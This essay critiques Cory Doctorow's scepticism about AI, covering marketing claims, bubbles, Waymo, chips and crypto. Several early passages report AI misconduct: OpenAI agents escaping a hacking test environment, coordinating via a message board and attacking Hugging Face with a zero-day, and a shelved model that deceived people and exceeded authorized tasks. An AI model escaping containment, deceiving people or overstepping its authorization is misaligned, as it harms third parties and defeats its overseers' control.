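In June 2023 Doctorow mistook a warning about AI for sales talk. An Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, had told a conference that an AI drone in a simulation killed its operator because he kept calling off its strikes. No such simulation took place, and Hamilton later said he had been describing a thought experiment. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (2023), Doctorow wrote that Hamilton told the story "because it's got a business-model". But Hamilton ran AI tests for the Air Force and had no AI to sell, and he was warning his audience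 not to rely on AI too much.

Other people with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Alan Turing predicted in 1951, when there was no AI industry to advertise, that machines would probably take control one day. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. All of these people may be wrong about AI, but the marketing theory does not explain their warnings.

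Companies are harder to judge because they can profit from looking careful. In 2019 OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full, got a lot of publicity, and released it all within nine months. It made larger sacrifices in the autumn of 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters described reports that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

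OpenAI gave up a major release in an autumn when its sales barely grew. This was not a great sacrifice, since the pause lasted less than two weeks and a replacement was out by November. But a company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. A cynic might argue that any company would hold back a model that lies and exceeds its instructions because it is a bad product, but that would still mean OpenAI did not invent the danger for its advertisements.

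The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, is the hardest case for Doctorow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the platform's servers. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

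Doctorow explains the attack in *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026). A simple program asks the chatbot for a command, runs it, reports the result and asks for the next one. The chatbot draws on records of old hacking contests, in which teams sometimes cheated by leaving each other messages on insecure websites and nearly always bragged. He says American middle-schoolers have been getting around school filters in this way for about two decades, so he sees no "worrying initiative" in it.

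He is right about the loop, which is roughly how AI agents work, and he may be right about the bragging. But his description of the chatbot as a front end to a database of earlier contests must be incomplete. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI said the models had found and used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model could learn how to look for such a flaw from old contest records, but those records would not contain this one.

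The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous". OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and attacked a business partner, and California sued it over the attack in November. He adds that a company under attack has little reason to care where the attacker got the idea. This is a good answer to Doctorow, because his explanation makes the agents seem less mysterious without making them seem any safer.

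Doctorow also stretches Vinsel's idea in the September post. Vinsel asks critics to check sellers' claims before repeating them, but Doctorow writes that repeating a story about how dangerous the products are always helps the companies raise money. By that rule, critics should keep quiet even about a danger they have confirmed is real.

Five days later, Doctorow partly revised this view. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), he reports the computer scientist Cal Newport's view that AI executives really are terrified, and says Newport "makes a good case". Doctorow now thinks that AI bosses include both true believers and cynics who use the fear to sell "modestly useful utility software". This is more plausible than explaining the warnings only as boasts, but much harder to test, because it fits any warning, whether sincere or not.

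Doctorow remains unworried about AI destroying humanity, as Jain noted in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (July 2026). As a materialist, he accepts that people might someday build a conscious machine, but he doesn't think larger language models lead there. He compares the hope to breeding faster horses until one gives birth to a locomotive. But machines can do harm whether or not they are conscious, as agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. His argument therefore works much better against giving chatbots rights than against keeping them under control.

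### "That's what they said about the web"

When critics call AI useless or overpriced, its promoters often answer that people said the same about the web. The security writer Daniel Miessler used this comparison against Doctorow in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025), writing that calling AI "auto-complete" is like the economist Paul Krugman saying in the 1990s that nobody would use the internet. Krugman's actual prediction, made in 1998 and also badly wrong, was that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had.

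Doctorow had already replied in March 2025 that the web's doubters were wrong, but that people had also doubted Quibi, Beanie Babies and the Segway. Quibi was a streaming service for phones that raised $1.75 billion and announced its closure about six months after launch. The Segway was a two-wheeled scooter that its makers expected to change how cities were built.

Doctorow's argument is logically correct. People remember those who doubted the web because it succeeded, and have mostly forgotten those who were right about Quibi. But his examples show only that some doubted products fail, which nobody denies. Like the example of the web, they don't establish whether AI will succeed or fail, and one has to look at AI itself to judge that.

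AI differs from Doctorow's examples. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025, far more people than ever rode a Segway or watched Quibi. Beanie Babies sold in huge numbers, but largely because collectors expected to resell them at a profit. People subscribe to chatbots to use them, not to resell the answers. They do buy AI shares to resell, so Beanie Babies are a fair comparison for the shares but not for the product.

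The web is a weaker precedent for AI's promoters than they seem to notice. The Nasdaq index, full of internet companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. People who thought web companies were overpriced were right, even though the web became important and some of those companies later became the largest in the world. Someone who thinks AI will be as important as the web could reasonably refuse to buy shares in AI companies.

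### From party tricks to plug-ins

In the 2023 essay, Doctorow described what AI was good at as "party-tricks". In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (September 2025), he argued that whether people love using AI or find it hellish depends on who is in charge. A centaur is a person who uses a machine as an assistant, and a reverse centaur is a person made to assist a machine. This was already a large change from the 2023 essay, since a technology that delights skilled people who choose to use it has a real use.

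By July 2026, Doctorow was using a chatbot himself. In Pluralistic's *Discernment*, he describes running one on his own computer to check his posts for typos, and defends this against readers who think it immoral. He says chatbots can give useful information only to experts, who can tell good output from bad. He gives the example of a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conversation looked impressive to him, but he admits he could not have told it from nonsense.

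The rule is sensible for someone who wants to learn history from a chatbot, but it is too strict for work that is hard to do and easy to check, such as finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, formulas of a certain kind never turn two different inputs into the same output. If somebody writes out such formulas and two different inputs that give the same output, ordinary algebra software can confirm the result, even if the person running it doesn't understand why it matters.

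That summer Doctorow's tone varied more than his position. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, he wrote that without the investment bubble people would call AI's applications "plug-ins", and would use and abuse them like any other technology. A week later, in *Why businesses lie about AI* (2026), he claimed that if Donald Trump switched off all of another country's chatbots tomorrow, "nothing would change" there. He summed up his view in the title *LLMs are real, AI is fake*. He accepts that the programs exist and do some things well, but denies that they have a mind or that one is coming. In November, *Separable* (2026) introduced AI as confronting people with "mathematics without mathematicians", a very different example from personality quizzes and playlists.

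The Jacobin interview contains his most interesting new argument, which fits badly with his earlier ones. He says that AI replaces theory with brute force: computers are fed enough examples to find patterns nobody has explained. Investors can buy computers, but theory comes from experts, who are often not rich and can refuse to work for people they dislike. Investors therefore love a technology that lets them spend money instead of relying on experts. But in July he was still writing that AI "can't do the jobs" it is replacing. If money can now buy what only experts could supply before, AI must be doing a good part of the experts' work. If it can't, investors are paying for something they will not get, and the experts will regain their power once employers notice.

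## What each bubble leaves behind

If employers decide that AI cannot do the work, investors may stop paying for it. In his December 2023 column *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow asked what would be left if they did. The column appeared in the science fiction magazine Locus and, in a different version, on Pluralistic. He thinks that all bubbles do harm, but that some leave things people can use, which he later called "productive residue", while others leave almost nothing.

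### Office chairs, fiber and digital art

Doctorow's main example of a bubble that left something useful behind is the dotcom bubble. He recalls in Locus that in San Francisco in 2001 he met a startup founder selling new office chairs on the sidewalk for $50 each and servers for $250, with customers' data included. He thinks the people mattered more than the equipment. The boom had drawn art and humanities students into web jobs, where they learned to program at investors' expense. After the crash, they could build what they liked, with cheap servers and no investor demanding rapid growth.

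Some programmers also gained a useful skill from crypto by learning Rust, a secure programming language. Otherwise, Doctorow writes, crypto left "bad digital art and worse Austrian economics". Austrian economics is a school of thought popular with bitcoin's supporters.

He draws the same contrast between two companies that collapsed amid accounting fraud. The energy trader Enron left almost nothing, whereas WorldCom left fiber-optic cable that still carries internet traffic, including, he says, his own.

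The histories of WorldCom and Enron are more complicated than Doctorow suggests. WorldCom's main fraud was to record everyday costs, largely fees for using other companies' lines, as investments, although Doctorow wrote in May 2026 that it had falsified billions of dollars' worth of orders for fiber and then installed the fiber. Honest rivals laid a great deal of fiber in the same years, and Enron built a fiber network too. Doctorow credits Enron with one useful legacy, a huge collection of emails that researchers used to study language and social networks. A federal energy regulator released the emails after investigating the company, although Doctorow says executives published them to avoid the cost of sorting them for a creditors' lawsuit.

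Uber is his weakest example. In the Locus column he says Uber lost money on every ride and would collapse when it ran out of "suckers", and he compares AI's users to Uber's passengers, whose rides investors subsidized. Two months later Uber reported its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion for 2023, and it made $2.8 billion the next year. A company can lose investors' money for a decade and still find enough customers who will pay full price.

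### Value and tolerance of error

To work out which kind of bubble AI was, Doctorow sorted its uses by how much customers would pay and how many mistakes they could tolerate.

| Use | What customers pay | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of characters for teenagers' role-playing games | $10 a month | Almost nothing |
| Filler text that helps recipe websites rank in searches | $500 a month | Nothing the customer cares about |
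| An app that describes a blind person's surroundings | $100 a month | Little for the color of a shirt, perhaps a life at a street crossing |
| Driving taxis or reading X-rays | Up to the wages of the people replaced | Injury, death or a missed cancer |

Doctorow considers the first three uses low-value. The uses that would justify the investment are at the bottom of the table, where mistakes are dangerous. In Locus, he says he cannot think of any use that is both lucrative and tolerant of mistakes.

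Doctorow uses radiology to explain why he expected the valuable uses to fail. A hospital could have a radiologist read each scan, compare the result with the program's and look again if they disagree. This would catch more tumors but take more of the radiologist's time, making care both better and more expensive. Doctorow says investors are instead counting on hospitals to fire most of their radiologists and have the rest approve the program's findings at speed. That makes the remaining radiologists reverse centaurs, people who serve a machine. They are likely to do the job badly, because someone who has watched a machine be right hundreds of times stops looking carefully.

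Revenue from the low-value uses would then have to cover the full cost of the large models they run on, which companies built in the hope of selling more valuable uses. If game art and spam do not bring in enough to pay for electricity, staff and the training of new models, the owners will switch off the servers, and the blind customer will lose the app too.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, quotes a similar argument from Bill Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist. Janeway says businesses tolerate few errors, and almost none when the stakes are high. He thinks small models trained for one task could avoid this problem, as could consumer entertainment, where mistakes matter less.

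Estimating revenue from Doctorow's prices also requires the number of customers. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 50 million paying subscribers. At the standard $20 a month, they would pay $12 billion a year, mostly for uses he would call low-value.

The bigger problem is that Doctorow treats a task's tolerance for error as fixed, when it depends on how easily someone can catch the errors. A bug in a bank's software can be disastrous, but programmers can test the code before anyone relies on it. In the comments on the Locus column, a reader suggested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as a counterexample, and several programmers replied that it hardly helped them. Programming has since become one of the AI companies' most lucrative markets.

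### Cruise, Waymo and the radiologists

Doctorow's main evidence about driving is Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a woman 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its cars off the road. Doctorow leaves out that a human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. He also says Cruise had replaced each driver with 1.5 remote supervisors. That number, from The New York Times, covered operations staff in general, and Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

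He was right about Cruise's prospects. General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

But he was wrong to write that cars were "nowhere near driving themselves". Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco. A Locus reader hinted at this in a comment under the column. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

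Waymo compared crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, through June 2026, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo gives a reduction of 95%, or about three instead of 58. Waymo did the analysis itself. It said in an earlier edition that it used human crash rates for surface streets, so the figures may not be a good measure of safety on freeways.

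On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then stopped all its US freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its taxis kept running on city streets.

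Doctorow's point about labor costs has also held up poorly. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. But his prediction that such uses would fail commercially once investors stopped subsidizing them is still untested, because investors put another $16 billion into Waymo that same month.

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested AI on breast scans from more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. In the trial, a program picked out the riskiest scans for two readers and sent the others to one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. AI reduced the work and improved the result, whereas Doctorow had said it should make radiology more expensive in order to make it more accurate. But a radiologist still read every scan, and a country that normally uses only one reader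 would save less work.

### What it costs to answer a question

In September 2025, Doctorow claimed that every new customer added to AI companies' losses, and wrote that every generation of AI had cost far more than the last. He contrasted this with the early web, which got cheaper with each generation of technology and more profitable with each customer.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

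This does not fully answer Doctorow, because he was writing about new models and Epoch measured a fixed level of performance. Customers often want the newest model, and they give it longer tasks, so a company's bills can rise even while last year's abilities become almost free.

An anonymous blogger replied more directly in *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow* (Doctorow took the quoted phrase from the technology critic Ed Zitron). The blogger agrees that AI is a bubble but thinks companies make money on each answer they sell. Anyone can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. Companies that rent out access to other firms' open models have no reason to do so at a loss, and they charge about as much as the developers do. The blogger quotes an estimate that a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month costs about $3 to serve.

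That estimate leaves out research, salaries and training the next model, so a company could profit from every answer and still go bankrupt. But Anthropic's operating loss is shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each customer adds to the losses.

In *The AI that we'll have after AI* (October 2025), Doctorow said he would not be surprised if no giant model stayed online after a crash. But if answers sell for more than they cost to produce, someone could buy a bankrupt company's models cheaply and keep them running without training new ones.

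### Chips and open models

Doctorow has become more optimistic about what the AI bubble will leave behind. In 2023 he was "skeptical" that paying customers could keep the large models running. He expected small models and people trained in statistics to survive, but thought developers would stop producing better small models once nobody paid for the large ones they were derived from. By October 2025 he thought cheap chips, statisticians looking for work, and open models that nobody had bothered to make efficient would be worth salvaging. In May 2026 he compared AI to WorldCom, which left behind usable fiber-optic cable, and crypto to Enron, which left behind little of use.

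The chips are the weakest item on the list. In September 2025 Doctorow wrote that tens of thousands of them normally burned out during a single 54-day training run. In October he accused AI companies of accounting fraud for assuming that chips last five years. He put their real life at two to three years, and said that chips run really hard burn out in 54 days. The 54-day figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 chips, so tens of thousands could not have failed. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the run 220 times. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, only 1.3% would have been lost, or about 9% a year. At that rate, more than 60% would still work after five years.

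In May 2026, Doctorow said instead that the chips would survive the crash if their owners did not run them too hot and hard. That is more plausible, but a working chip can be too slow or use too much electricity to be worth running. CoreWeave, the former crypto miner, said in late 2025 that all its chips of a type introduced in 2020 were rented out, but that was during a boom, and CoreWeave had an interest in saying so.

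Fiber is also a poor comparison because it stays useful longer than chips do. Unused cable can sit in the ground for years, and new equipment at each end can make it carry far more data. Chips age more like the dotcom servers, which were cheap for a while and then obsolete. The buildings might outlast the chips, but in July 2026 Doctorow predicted that companies would never finish or switch on many of their data centers, and that some of the empty shells would be good only for laser tag or detention camps.

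His argument is stronger for open models. He runs several on a laptop, and his best example is a voice assistant that the engineer Pete Warden demonstrated on a chip costing a few dollars. With the assistant built into a dishwasher, the owner could press a button and ask why the plates were coming out dirty. It needs no internet connection, so it cannot send the owner's conversation to anyone.

Doctorow probably exaggerates how much easy improvement remains, though. He says American companies had little reason to make models efficient because waste impressed investors. But Epoch found falling costs, which suggest that developers have been working hard on efficiency.

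Nobody can yet test his 2023 prediction about open models after a crash, because investment has continued and companies are still releasing open models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba did not release the weights of its new Qwen4-Max, which shows that the supply of open models could shrink even without a crash.

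### Crypto after the crash

Doctorow remained certain that crypto would "go to zero" even as he warmed to AI, but it had not done so by December 2026. Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its price between November 2021 and November 2022, then recovered and passed $126,000 in October 2025. By the end of 2025 it was about 30% below that record. His forecast has no date, so it could still come true, but crypto survived the crash he was writing about in 2023.

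Stablecoins, tokens that issuers promise to exchange for a dollar each, are a better argument against Doctorow than a high price is, because some people in countries with high inflation use them to save in dollars. There were about $300 billion of them by late 2025. Doctorow doesn't mention them. His own example of a useful legacy is Metalabel, a service that applies ideas from crypto to ordinary bank accounts so that artists who work together can divide their income automatically. He calls this "small ball" compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars people lost.

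### Smuggled in or forced on people

Leftover equipment is useful only if people want to do something with it. In *The AI bubble isn't like the internet bubble* (26 May 2026), Doctorow argued that office workers had wanted the web so much that they smuggled it past their employers. If the computer department blocked email attachments, they used Hotmail or sent customers a link to the file. Earlier workers had brought in their own Apple II computers to use the spreadsheet program VisiCalc. By contrast, he says, bosses are forcing AI on workers.

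Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported that some Amazon staff were giving an AI tool unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using it. Usage figures from a company where this happens are weak evidence of whether the tool helps.

But workers also brought AI into their workplaces without approval. Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project at MIT, found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The survey was small, and the anonymous blogger misreports the finding as 90% of employees. Still, these workers were doing what Doctorow admires in the web's early users.

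His idea of the reverse centaur explains this better than his contrast with the web does. In an earlier post that month, Doctorow (2026) wrote that workers who say AI has ruined their jobs and workers who say it has improved them are both right, because it matters most whom the technology serves. One worker may sneak a program into the office while another has to use the same program to meet a quota.

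### Who pays for the leftovers

In May 2026, Doctorow wrote that he could easily imagine post-crash AI projects as good as the websites that followed the dotcom bust, and that he might still be using them in 20 years. He added, in capitals, that this would not be worth it. Small savers would pay for the crash, since many US workers now depend on invested pensions instead of guaranteed ones, and even a fund that buys the whole market puts much of their money into AI.

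Doctorow says seven AI companies make up 35% of the S&P 500, the main US share index, and that the crash will wipe out at least 35% of the US stock market. For the seven alone to cause that loss, they would all have to become worthless, but they also sell things such as advertising, phones and software, and would still have those businesses. If their shares fell by 65%, as in his comparison of Amazon with Target, the index would lose about 23%, or more if other shares fell too.

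The median US worker has only $955 saved for retirement, by Doctorow's figure, and so cannot lose much directly. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Doctorow argues more convincingly that when retirees lose their savings, they stop spending, businesses close, and governments cut services, so people who never owned a share could lose their jobs.

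The usual defense of bubbles is that the public gains far more from new technology than investors do. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the US kept only 3.7% of the value of their ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went mainly to consumers. AI could therefore do a lot of good even if it is a terrible investment.

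Harford then asked historians about the British railway manias, the standard example of a useful bubble, and they were less enthusiastic. William Quinn told him that Britain got a badly designed network that still causes problems, while much of Europe planned its lines centrally. Promoters sometimes started three or four rival routes between the same places. This supports Doctorow's view that people could have had the useful parts without the swindle, though a government would have had to choose the right things to build.

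DeLong (2025), in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, expects companies that sell their own language models to be bad businesses, partly because Google, Meta and Amazon will give similar services away to protect their monopolies. But he thinks the spending will leave better models for everyone, improved power grids and chips that scientists can use. He and Doctorow largely agree about what will be left, but DeLong expects a milder crash, something like the one in 2000. His forecast depends on shareholders, rather than lenders, having paid for most of the construction.

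That condition is becoming harder to meet. According to Fortune (2026), bonds paid for more than three-quarters of America's railroad building in the late 19th century, so many companies went bankrupt whenever revenue fell. Until recently, Fortune reported, investors were reassured that big technology companies were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits. But Meta, one of the richest of these companies, borrowed $30 billion in a single bond sale in October 2025.
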